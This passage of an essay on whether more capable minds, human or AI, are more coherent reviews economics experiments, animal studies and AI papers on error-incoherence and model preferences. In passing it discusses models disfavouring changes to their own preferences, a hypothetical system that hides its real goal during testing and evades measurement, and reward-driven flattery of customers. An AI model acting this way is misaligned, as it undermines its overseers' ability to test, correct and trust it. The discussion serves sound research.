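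In a set of slides on the same question, Shulman lists three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or the step from their level to ours may be the hard one. The third possibility is that the ancestor we share with them had an unusually extensible nervous system. In that case, all the intelligent animals on Earth depend on the same lucky event, and we observe them only because our own evolution also required it.

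Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, a critical review of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' paper, makes a broader version of the last point. Eyes, wings and other features evolved many times, but only within the branch of life whose cells have nuclei, so they may all depend on something that branch inherited. The review also argues that because only one species has technological intelligence, we have strong evidence against expecting it elsewhere. It compares estimating when intelligence will evolve on other planets to using the history of English to predict when aliens will change their vowels. The point about shared inheritance is good, but the one about uniqueness is weaker, because we would also see only one such species if the first to develop technological intelligence had prevented others from developing it.

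None of these animals has built a civilization. Even if they were fully independent cases, they could only show how easily minds reach a level below the minimum, not what happens to coherence above it. Some may also have failed to build one for reasons other than intelligence. Dolphins can't light a fire or hold a chisel, so a dolphin species could reason well enough for science and still leave no archaeological evidence.

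Mills and colleagues expect astronomers to be able to test their model by looking for signs of technology on distant planets. A discovery would add a second civilization-building species to the sample and make it much less plausible that the last step is extremely improbable. But industrial gas in a planet's atmosphere would not show how long its makers had been capable of industry before they began, or whether they could stick to a plan.

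## Whether being near the minimum explains human incoherence

Comparisons among people, animals and organizations can test premise 2, that humans are incoherent largely because they are near the minimum. Salamon's post describes one way that being near the minimum could cause incoherence.

### Why people ignore their own good advice

In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Salamon distinguishes the verbal systems that people reason with, which are much better at abstract reasoning, from the motivational systems that drive their behaviour. She knows that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her, that ice cream is unhealthy and that exercise would help her reach her goals, but knowing this doesn't change what frightens or tempts her. She can overrule those feelings by conscious effort, but calls such overrides "rare and costly".

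People can also retrain these feelings. Someone who walks across the glass floor often enough may stop expecting to fall, and someone who keeps picturing ice cream as disgusting may stop wanting it. But this retraining isn't automatic either, so most people never do it.

Premise 2 also requires this split to narrow as ability grows, which doesn't follow from the split's existence. Suppose Priya makes 100 decisions a week, and in 20 of them she can think of something better to do than what she feels like doing. She overrides her feelings in a quarter of those cases, so she acts against her own judgment 15 times a week. If greater ability let her override them in three quarters of the cases, that number would fall to 5. But if it only improved her reasoning, she might think of something better in 40 cases and still override her feelings in a quarter of them. She would then act on the better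 idea 10 times a week instead of 5, but she would be less coherent because she would act against her judgment 30 times instead of 15.

If someone sees *S* better options and acts on a share *q* of them, she acts against her judgment *S*(1 − *q*) times. This number falls as ability grows only if her control over her behaviour improves enough to outweigh the growing number of better options she sees. Salamon doesn't discuss whether it would, since her post is about people as they are.

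Salamon also writes that she knows people far more strategic than she is and sees clear ways to become more like them. If practice can make someone more coherent without making her more intelligent, a lack of intelligence can't be the whole cause of incoherence. A supporter of premise 2 could reply that a more capable mind wouldn't need the practice.

For animals, the mechanism predicts a dip in coherence that begins when abstract reasoning appears, because a mind without it has no considered judgment to act against. This kind of incoherence should disappear, if it ever does, in minds where reasoning controls behavior. Humans would be somewhere in the dip.

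### Do cleverer people make more consistent choices?

If a lack of ability makes people incoherent, more able people should be more coherent. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied 1,066 people training to drive lorries for an American company. In one experiment, the trainees made six choices between a fixed payment, which rose each time, and a lottery that stayed the same, such as an even chance of winning $10 or $2. A cautious trainee might switch to the fixed payment early and a bold one late, but nobody should switch back, because anyone who prefers $5 to the lottery should also prefer $6. In another experiment, the trainees chose between $80 later and a smaller sum sooner.

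The trainees also took a pattern-completion test with shapes, a common measure of IQ. The top quarter of scorers were about 25% more likely than the bottom quarter to be consistent in the lottery choices and about 15% more likely to be consistent in the choices over time. The pattern held after Burks and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income and personality.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used a more general test. Over the internet, 1,182 Dutch adults divided points between two accounts, X and Y, in 25 rounds. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from round to round. At the end, a computer picked one round and one account at random, and the participant received money for the points in that account.

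Suppose a participant called Eva can have 100 points in X, or give up two of them for every point she wants in Y. She chooses 20 in X and 40 in Y. In another round X and Y are swapped, and she chooses 40 in X and 20 in Y. In each round she could have had the mix she chose in the other one, with 20 points left over, so her two choices imply opposite preferences between the mixes.

This is a preference cycle with two options. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference tests for such cycles among any number of options. Choices pass the test exactly when the options can be scored so that the person always chose the highest-scoring one available. The test assumes that people prefer more to less. *GARP for Kids* explains that this assumption lets researchers rank two options that were never offered together, because someone who turns down a large portion has also implicitly turned down a smaller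 one.

To measure how badly each person failed the test, Choi and colleagues calculated how much that person's budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. Each mix that Eva turned down would have used 80 of her 100 points. Cutting her budgets by 20% would therefore remove the contradiction, so her score is 0.80. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

In the 2013 working paper, Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. A 2010 draft reports that 45.2% of participants scored above 0.95, a common cut-off for being close to consistent. Less educated people scored 2.6 percentage points lower than more educated people, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger people. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier version of the test, even though its 50 rounds gave them more chances to contradict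 themselves. But they took the test in a laboratory, so they may have paid more attention.

Choi and colleagues also had scores for 467 participants on a three-question reasoning test. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the participant has to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though most people first think of 10. Participants who scored higher were slightly more consistent.

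Consistent choices can still be foolish. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people put nearly all their points in the same account every time, even when points in the other account were cheaper. Their choices were perfectly consistent but wasted money, because the two accounts were equally likely to pay out. When Choi and colleagues recalculated the scores to also test whether people treated the two accounts as interchangeable, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They point out that people who find a problem too complicated may adopt a simple rule that makes their choices consistent. Low ability can therefore cause either consistency or inconsistency.

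### Patience and sticking to a plan

The studies above mostly measure consistency among choices. The closest thing to a large body of evidence on stability over time is research on how heavily people discount delayed rewards. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found that more intelligent people discounted delayed rewards less, with an average correlation of −0.23. The correlation was weaker in studies where chance decided whether participants received the reward they chose.

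But impatience alone isn't incoherence, because exponential discounters never reverse their plans, however impatient they are. With hyperbolic discounting, greater patience makes reversals rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The man who gave up £110 to have £100 a day sooner had an impatience *k* of 0.2. If his *k* were 0.05, the £110 would be worth about £105 to him when the £100 came due, so he would wait. But if the larger reward were only £104, it would be worth about £99 to him, and he would again take the £100.

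Burks and colleagues separated the two kinds of impatience with a formula in which a reward of size *A* after *D* periods is worth

*V* = *A* × *β* × *δ*^*D*

An immediate reward is worth *A*. The factor *δ* reflects ordinary impatience, while *β* is an extra penalty on any reward that isn't available today. Only a *β* below 1 makes people reverse their plans as a reward gets closer. IQ correlated at 0.14 with *β* and 0.13 with *δ*, so more intelligent trainees tended to discount delayed rewards slightly less on both measures.

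This result fits poorly with Salamon's mechanism. If greater intelligence helped mainly by letting reason overrule temptation, it should be related more strongly to *β*, because only *β* measures the extra weight people give to today. Burks and colleagues suggest instead that people with weaker cognitive skills have a less precise sense of what complicated or distant options are worth, and tend to avoid options they can't judge precisely. On this explanation, the problem arises when people work out what the options are worth, before any struggle over whether to act on that judgment.

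The same trainees provide some evidence about whether people act on the goals they profess. Most had borrowed the cost of their training from the company, which would cancel the debt if they stayed for a year. More than half left before then and owed the whole debt. Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were about twice as likely as those in the bottom quarter to stay for at least six months.

A game that tested planning also predicted who would leave the job, and accounting for it weakened the link between IQ and leaving. Players took turns adding 1, 2 or 3 to a running total and tried to be the one to reach 15. A player who works backwards from 15 can see that whoever brings the total to 11 can always win. People who could do this may also have been better at planning routes, or at judging beforehand whether they would like the job. Some who left early may have been reacting sensibly to what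 they had learned about weeks away from home, and about a quarter of those who left had been dismissed.

| Measure | People studied | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Not switching back, lottery choices | About 1,000 trainee drivers | 0.22 |
| Not switching back, choices over time | About 1,000 trainee drivers | 0.21 |
| Consistency across 25 budgets | 467 Dutch adults | 0.19 |
| Patience | 24 studies | 0.23 |
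| Staying six months in the job | About 1,000 trainee drivers | 0.18 |

These correlations all support the view that ability makes people more coherent, but they are small. With a correlation of 0.22, someone more able than 84% of people would, on average, be more consistent than only about 59%.

The true relationship may be stronger, because a handful of choices is a noisy measure. The drivers' consistency in the lottery choices correlated at only 0.24 with their consistency in choices over time. If both are poor measures of a single trait, the correlation between IQ and that trait would be about 0.22/√0.24, or 0.45. But a bored trainee might do badly on the IQ test and also make inconsistent lottery choices, so some of the correlation may come from differences in attention.

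A supporter of premise 2 could also argue that the human range is too narrow to show much. If Yudkowsky is right that all humans fall within a narrow band, a small improvement across that band could become a large one across all possible minds. But nothing in the human data shows that the trend continues beyond the band.

### Biases that intelligence doesn't reduce

Some kinds of incoherence don't seem to decrease as ability rises, even within the human range. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These include framing effects, in which people's choices depend on how the same facts are described. For example, a shopper might buy mince labelled "80% lean" but not the same mince labelled "20% fat". They also include the sunk-cost effect,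 which keeps people watching a film they hate because they paid for the ticket, and the conjunction effect, in which people judge a flood caused by an earthquake to be more likely than a flood from any cause.

Several of these biases are strictly incoherent, because no stable set of preferences or beliefs would fit the answers people give. If premise 2 explained these biases, more able people should show them less.

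In another experiment, Stanovich and West found that ability did help people avoid some other mistakes. One was probability matching. If a light is red at random 70% of the time, people often guess red 70% of the time, which makes them right in only 58% of cases. They would be right in 70% if they always guessed red. Another was belief bias, which is accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true.

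The difference may depend partly on whether people notice a problem to solve. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a question. A person who sees only the "80% lean" label can't compare it with the other label, so nothing prompts her to check whether her choice is consistent. The truck drivers, by contrast, faced many similar choices in a row. Those with higher IQs were also less likely to avoid good gambles when they could only win, and less likely to take bad gambles to escape a small certain loss.

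This fits Salamon's description of people who can see that a strategy is useful once someone points it out but don't use it unprompted. It also makes her explanation weaker support for premise 2, because people with more reasoning ability don't seem to use that ability unprompted either. If Priya becomes smarter but no more likely to check her choices, most of her framing errors will remain.

The missing correlations may understate the effect of ability. Much of this research used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and a narrow range of ability makes correlations harder to detect. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, by Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), cites several studies in which scores on rationality tests rose with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. So ability seems to reduce some kinds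 of incoherence slightly and to have little effect on others, which is much less than premise 2 requires.

### Monkeys and slime moulds

If human biases came from being near the minimum ability needed for civilization, animals far below that minimum shouldn't have the same biases for that reason. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food. When one food became cheaper, the monkeys bought more of it, much as a consistent shopper would.

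The monkeys were less consistent about gambles. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of apple and sometimes added a second, while another showed it two pieces and sometimes took one away. Both gave the same amount on average, but the capuchins preferred to trade with the first. Like people, they apparently judged what they received against what they had just seen, and disliked losses more than they liked equal gains.

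Even an organism without a brain can be inconsistent. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single huge cell that spreads towards food and avoids light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2011) let it choose between foods that varied in quality and in how brightly lit they were. Its preferences formed a ranking without cycles, but adding a third, worse option changed its preference between the other two.

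Slime moulds are nowhere near general intelligence, so nearness to it can't explain their inconsistency. It probably doesn't explain the capuchins' dislike of losses either. The simplest explanation is that minds, and even single cells, judge options by comparing them with whatever else is around, perhaps because this takes less work than giving each option a fixed value. Humans may have inherited or reinvented this habit, and if so, it is much older than the ability to build a civilization.

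This doesn't rule out Salamon's mechanism for the incoherence she mostly writes about, such as resolving to exercise and then not doing it. Slime moulds can't make resolutions and break them, so her mechanism may explain why people do, even if it doesn't explain why framing affects people's choices. But premise 2 is about human incoherence as a whole, and the animal evidence shows that part of it has other causes.

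### A survey of sixty minds

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed almost the opposite of premise 2. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He suspects this is because complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, and because pursuing a single goal severely constrains everything a system does.

He tested the theory by asking 14 researchers, most with backgrounds in both neuroscience and machine learning, for their opinions. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which he described, in several wordings, as how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed set of goals. He didn't tell them his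 hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities, so raters couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other.

The entities that raters judged smarter tended to be the ones that other raters judged less coherent. This was true among living things, among organizations and among machine-learning models. At the same judged intelligence, raters judged the models far less coherent than living things. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that this gap may exist because evolution keeps extra intelligence only when an animal uses it to survive and reproduce.

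He calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. The raters were few and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, which suggests they understood the question about coherence differently. He also notes that raters may have mistaken their own ignorance for incoherence. People understand less of what a crow does than of what a sea anemone does, so a crow could seem more erratic even if it were just as coherent.

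Critics go further and argue that the raters were judging simplicity. A thermostat's behaviour is easy to sum up as keeping a room at 20 degrees, but it will leave the heating on even if someone opens a window. An oak tree seems coherent because people need only a short description to predict what it will do, but it would never pull a lever to release water, however dry it got. A thirsty rat that tries the lever acts more like something with a goal. The slime mould experiment supports this criticism because it found inconsistency in an organism that most people would probably rate as simple and single-minded.

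Another objection is that capable agents have more ways to go wrong. A person who runs the heater with the window open looks foolish because she could have closed the window, while a thermostat that does the same doesn't, because it can't close windows. As a mind becomes more capable, the best thing it could do may improve faster than what it usually does, so it would look more wasteful even while getting better results. Priya's 30 failures a week are an example.

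The way the list was made could also have created some of the correlation. Suppose organizations are scored from 1 to 10 for intelligence and for coherence, the two scores are unrelated, and people have heard of an organization only if its scores add up to at least 12. A famous organization with an intelligence of 3 must then have a coherence of 9 or 10. One with an intelligence of 10 can have any coherence from 2 up, which averages 6 if all scores are equally common. The smarter famous organizations would therefore tend to be less coherent, even though organizations in general show no such pattern. The lists of people and machine-learning models could have the same problem, because Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known ones. The problem is probably smaller for animals, which don't become familiar by being well organized.

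The survey also separates intelligence from effectiveness more sharply than most discussions of AI do. Sohl-Dickstein told the raters to ignore how well an entity uses its intelligence, so a brilliant procrastinator could rank very high. He suggests that an agent can achieve roughly its raw capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently would then achieve more than one with a capability of 10 that applies 80% (30 versus 8).

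Taken at face value, the survey fits the first half of the dip in coherence that Salamon's mechanism predicts, where minds become less coherent as they approach the human level. It provides little evidence about the second half. The only entities on the list that might be smarter than individual people are organizations, and at least one rater ranked every organization as smarter than every individual simply because organizations are made of people. Smarter organizations still tended to be rated less coherent, which is some evidence against a recovery. But an organization inherits its members' habits, so it is a poor stand-in for a much more capable mind. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the trend could reverse if sufficiently intelligent agents examined their own behaviour and made themselves more coherent.

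He would prefer measurements to opinions. For an organization, researchers could estimate the share of money or staff time spent on things unrelated to its mission. For AI models, they could test how much performance changes when the task is altered slightly. By 2026, researchers were measuring incoherence in models directly.

### Causes that more ability might not remove

Human incoherence has at least three plausible causes besides being near the minimum. Evolution added newer drives to older ones without reconciling them, so a man can want to keep his marriage and also want to flirt. Bodily needs keep changing what people want, so someone who shops while hungry may buy food she would not have chosen after lunch. And every mind has limited time and memory for working out what to do. Choi and colleagues mention similar reasons why people fail their test, including simple mistakes, shortcuts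 people take when finding the best choice would be too much work, and hidden influences on preferences that vary over time.

If these causes dominate, premise 2 is false even if humans are only just able to build a civilization. Suppose conflicting drives and bodily needs account for 70% of human incoherence, and a species evolves with the same drives and needs but far more ability. The added ability would remove at most 30% of the incoherence, and it might make some of the rest worse, since a more able person can find better excuses for giving in to a drive.

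Limited computation is harder to classify. A more capable species would have more computation, but it might also face larger problems. If one mind can just manage to check every set of three among 20 flats for cycles, a mind that could check 100 times as many sets would reach its limit at about 90 flats. If greater ability also brings more options to consider, as it usually has for people, minds could be short of computation at every level of ability, and being near the minimum would have little to do with the shortage.

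The weak conclusion can hold even if premise 2 is false. Human incoherence raised Ana's confidence from 50% to 75% that far more capable minds would be incoherent. If she learns that this incoherence comes mostly from hunger and conflicting evolved drives, which an AI system need not have, she has nearly as much reason to lower her estimate as she would if she accepted premises 1 and 2. She would then reach the weak conclusion without using the threshold claim.

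How much she should lower it depends on which causes AI systems share. A computer doesn't get hungry, but its computation is limited, so any human incoherence that comes from limited computation is still evidence about machines. AI systems could also have something like conflicting drives. Developers who train a system to do what users ask, and also to refuse some requests, may give it aims it can't always reconcile.

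## Whether systems far above human ability are more coherent

Even if far more capable AI systems lack the human causes of incoherence, the strong conclusion also requires that they gain no new causes of equal strength, which is the hard part of premise 3.

### Repair, redesign and training

A more capable mind may be better at noticing and repairing its own conflicts. The woman who paid £30 to end up with her old flat would have kept her money if she had spotted the cycle before the first swap. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that people may already do something like this when they form organizations with a mission. He adds that if intelligence and coherence started to rise together in AI systems, researchers should treat it as a warning sign.

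Resolving conflicts between its goals takes effort that a mind could use for something else. Suppose a mind loses five hours a week to these conflicts, and resolving them would take 1,000 hours. It would need almost four years to recover that time. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a LessWrong post, makes this point and adds that a mind with unlimited ambitions would have more reason to do the repairs first. The commenter also thinks that a very intelligent mind could leave its conflicts alone and still overpower a more coherent but less intelligent one. Noticing a conflict also doesn't settle which goal should give way, so two copies of the same mind might resolve it differently.

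AI systems are also easier to change than brains. Developers can copy a system, alter the copy, and go back to the original if the result is worse. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) changed the stated preferences of a language model (an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more) to match those of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's political bias fell, even in situations that the training hadn't covered. But developers can also add aims that clash with the old ones.

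Training may favour coherence, because companies want AI systems that finish long and difficult tasks, and a system that loses track of its aim halfway through won't finish many. RobertM argues that the leading companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that can complete such tasks reliably.

But training of this kind rewards steadiness within each task, which is different from having one set of goals across all tasks. A system could work steadily on a program for a week and still give two users opposite advice because they worded the same question differently. Sohl-Dickstein notes that people mostly use models in situations unlike those in training. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, even the training target usually isn't fixed, because the system learns partly from outdated experience and alongside other models that are also changing.

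### Why complexity might work against coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory depends mainly on the idea that sticking to a single goal is harder for a more complex system. Suppose a system meets 10 kinds of situation and can do one of two things in each. It then has 1,024 possible patterns of behaviour, and perhaps only one serves its goal best. With 20 kinds of situation, it has over a million. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper Sohl-Dickstein worked on, puts the idea more abstractly. If we picked a system at random from all those that change over time according to some rule, the chance that it would optimize a fixed goal would be zero.

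RobertM's rebuttal, which he had an AI model write, is that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet language models produce it easily because training doesn't pick systems at random. One of the paper's team agreed, and said the point was only that developers have to work for every useful property. That much weaker claim implies that coherence takes work, but not that it gets harder to achieve as ability grows, since better training methods might more than make up for the larger number of ways to go wrong.

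Hägele and colleagues also argue that random errors add up over a long task unless something corrects them. If a hiker in fog drifts a centimetre to the left or right at random with each step, she will typically be about 10 cm off course after 100 steps and a metre off after 10,000. With a compass, she could correct her course as she went. More capable minds may attempt longer tasks, but they may also be better at correcting their errors.

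Another commenter on RobertM's post distinguishes two ideas that people in this debate often conflate. "Relative coherence" is how well a mind's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. "Absolute coherence" is how much the mind can coordinate at all. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can now carry out far larger projects. Sohl-Dickstein's argument is mostly about relative coherence, while the argument from training is mostly about absolute coherence, so both could be right.

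### Measuring incoherent errors

Hägele and colleagues gave AI models the same tasks many times to see whether they went wrong in the same way each time. They split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose two kitchen scales weigh a 100-gram apple. The first reads 108 half the time and 112 the other half. Its average is 110, so its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 4. Variance therefore makes up 4/104 of its total error, which gives an error-incoherence of about 4%. The second reads 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average is right, so all its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 100%. The scales are about equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction,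 as a system with a steady but mistaken goal would be.

Some tests can only be passed or failed. If a model passes such a test in a share *p* of its attempts, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*, the chance that a model that has just failed would pass if it tried again.

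The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software and automatic tests check the fixes. Another set tested models on safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. For most tasks, the team collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were among the leading models at the time of the research in summer 2025, and several sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model. All of these models can write out their reasoning before they answer. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

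### Longer reasoning

On every task, the models' errors became more incoherent as their reasoning got longer, meaning that variance made up more of the error on questions a model reasoned about for longer on average. On SWE-bench, the same happened as models took more actions. On GPQA, the pattern was almost identical for every size of Qwen3, even though larger models got more answers right.

Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

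*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that result. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more regardless of the model, and the result would reflect the questions rather than the models.

When the team deliberately let models reason for longer, incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so long reasoning by itself probably doesn't cause much of the incoherence. A model that is already unsure may both reason for longer and answer less consistently.

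Averaging several answers worked much better. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging four answers cut the variance to about a quarter and left the bias unchanged. If variance and squared bias start out equal, that reduces incoherence from 50% to 20%. But a system that acts in the world often can't use this method, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated and averaged.

### Harder questions and larger models

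The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma3 models showed a similar result on the hardest questions, but Llama3 models did not.

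RobertM thinks the paper's summary emphasizes the wrong part of these results, because in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma3, incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group.

The clearest increase in incoherence with size came from tiny models trained to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. The largest had about 100 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. RobertM objects that the small models had a large bias because they lacked the ability to reach the target, not because they were aiming at something else. If so, the experiment provides little evidence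 about systems that pursue the wrong goal.

### A nearly perfect model can score as a mess

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is nearly perfect, but it scores as almost completely incoherent because over 99.9% of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so it scores as perfectly coherent.

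If a model passes each of a set of pass-or-fail tests 99% of the time, its error-incoherence is 99%, and if its pass rate improves to 99.9%, its incoherence rises to 99.9% too. Improvement lowers incoherence only if the remaining failures come mostly from tests that the model nearly always fails. That may have happened on the easy questions. The few errors that large models still made there could be firm misconceptions, or mistakes in the answer key, which the team assumed was fully correct.

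Another commenter points out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A good rock-paper-scissors player makes her moves unpredictable. A measure based on her moves instead of her results would count this skill as incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also admitted overstating some implications for AI safety, apologized for the sloppier parts of their blog post, and revised it. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract used "incoherence", and in the revised post they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

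But they defended the measure. They accepted that a broken, constant model counts as coherent. They also said that RobertM's nearly perfect model would be much better to have, because if it pursued a wrong goal, it probably wouldn't pursue the same one every time. They argued that training for better performance doesn't settle the question, because companies try to reduce total error, whether it comes from bias or variance.

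This defence works only if tests reveal the errors that matter. RobertM worries about a system that behaves well during testing and pursues its own goal later. The team replied that such a system's failures would count as bias, which is true once they happen. But suppose the system makes five random errors in 1,000 tests and hides its real goal throughout. Its score would reflect only those errors, so it would look incoherent and harmless even if it held that goal consistently.

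*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, greater ability might remove some and leave others.

### Do stated preferences become more consistent?

Mazeika and colleagues used a different measure and found a more regular trend in the opposite direction. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

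If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a preference cycle. For the largest models, under 1% did. The team also tried to give each outcome a score that would explain the model's choices. In their formula, the chance that a model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

*P* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here *μ* is an outcome's average score, *σ*² is the variance of that score, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If *x* scores 1 point more than *y* on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The scores predicted choices better for larger models.

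Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences had changed, particularly their strong ones. This fits Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would tend to protect those goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that today's models actively resist changes. The largest models also acted on their scores to some extent, naming their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time on open questions such as which painting to save from a fire.

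The results on delayed rewards were different. As models got larger, hyperbolic discounting better described their choices between $1,000 now and other sums later. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that large models put considerable weight on the future. But hyperbolic discounting also made the man abandon his plan to wait an extra day for £110 and take £100 instead. Larger models may therefore have more consistent preferences among outcomes while sharing a human inconsistency over time. The team didn't test for such reversals directly, and they left out models whose answers formed no consistent pattern.

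### Newer tests of preferences

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a set of scores to a fixed list of choices. They tested whether a model's preferences carry over to new versions of the same outcomes. For example, a model that would rather relieve some of a patient's pain than restore a painting should also choose relieving all of the pain over restoring the painting.

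The experiment used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any worse version. The experiment tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
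| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the middle-sized model did best with and without it. This is evidence against consistency rising steadily with size, though three models are a small sample. All three are probably more capable than most of the models Mazeika and colleagues tested, so consistency might rise with ability at first and then level off.

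The pass rate is also an imperfect measure. It is strict, because choosing a better version 48% of the time and a worse one 50% of the time counts as a failure. But a model that always picked the first option on the screen would pass every comparison, because each pair appears equally often in both orders and the model would choose every version exactly half the time. Readers therefore need to consider the pass rate alongside the trend measures that Ajayi and colleagues also used.

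Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments on a person's behalf, such as how much the person would pay for something. In examples with flights, flats and hotels, the judgments had large inconsistencies that no single set of preferences could explain. The models were guessing someone else's preferences, so they could have guessed badly while having consistent preferences of their own. But an AI system that shops for people might act on such guesses.

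Consistent answers may also have little to do with behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the quality of models' work changed when good work would earn them outcomes they had ranked highly. They conclude that consistent stated preferences are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect what it does in other contexts. Salamon mostly writes about coherence between actions and professed goals.

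### Why the two main results can both be true

Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model's failures at a task are alike, while Mazeika and colleagues measured whether its choices among outcomes fit a single ranking. A model could be consistent in one of these ways but not the other. For example, a cook might rank ten soups in the same order every day but never get the same result twice from one recipe. Another might make the same over-salted soup every day but keep changing his mind about which soup he likes best.

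The methods also treat randomness differently. If a model chooses the parrot in 12 of 20 attempts, Mazeika and colleagues' method records a mild preference for the parrot. Hägele and colleagues would study the switching. In one of the most extreme cases they found, Sonnet 4 kept switching between the two answers to a question about disconnection. Averaging many such answers could still produce a consistent ranking.

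Neither method directly measures whether a model sticks to a goal over weeks or months. A model usually has no memory of its earlier attempts at a question, so repeating the question is more like asking 30 copies of a person once each than asking one person every day for a month.

### Extending the trends beyond human ability

A member of Hägele's team argues that trends in model error often continue from toy systems to highly capable ones, and therefore predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. RobertM thinks experiments on tiny models can't justify extrapolating that far.

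Error-incoherence may not follow a reliable trend even if total error does, because it depends on whether bias or variance falls faster. Suppose squared bias and variance start out equal, and each tenfold increase in size cuts squared bias by 50% and variance by 40%. After six increases, error-incoherence is about 75%. If each increase cuts variance by 60% instead, it is about 21%. The results so far are too noisy and varied for us to tell which is more likely for systems far above human ability.

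Hägele and colleagues also describe a case in which greater ability would make errors more coherent. Some bias arises because a model hasn't fully learned what its developers reward, and some because the developers reward the wrong thing. Greater ability may reduce variance and the first kind of bias, but it won't correct the developers' mistake. If a company wants honest advice but rewards customer satisfaction, a more capable system may flatter customers more reliably. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second kind of bias would come to dominate in systems with badly chosen rewards. They believe the rewards in their own tasks had no serious flaws, so their results don't show how quickly this would happen.

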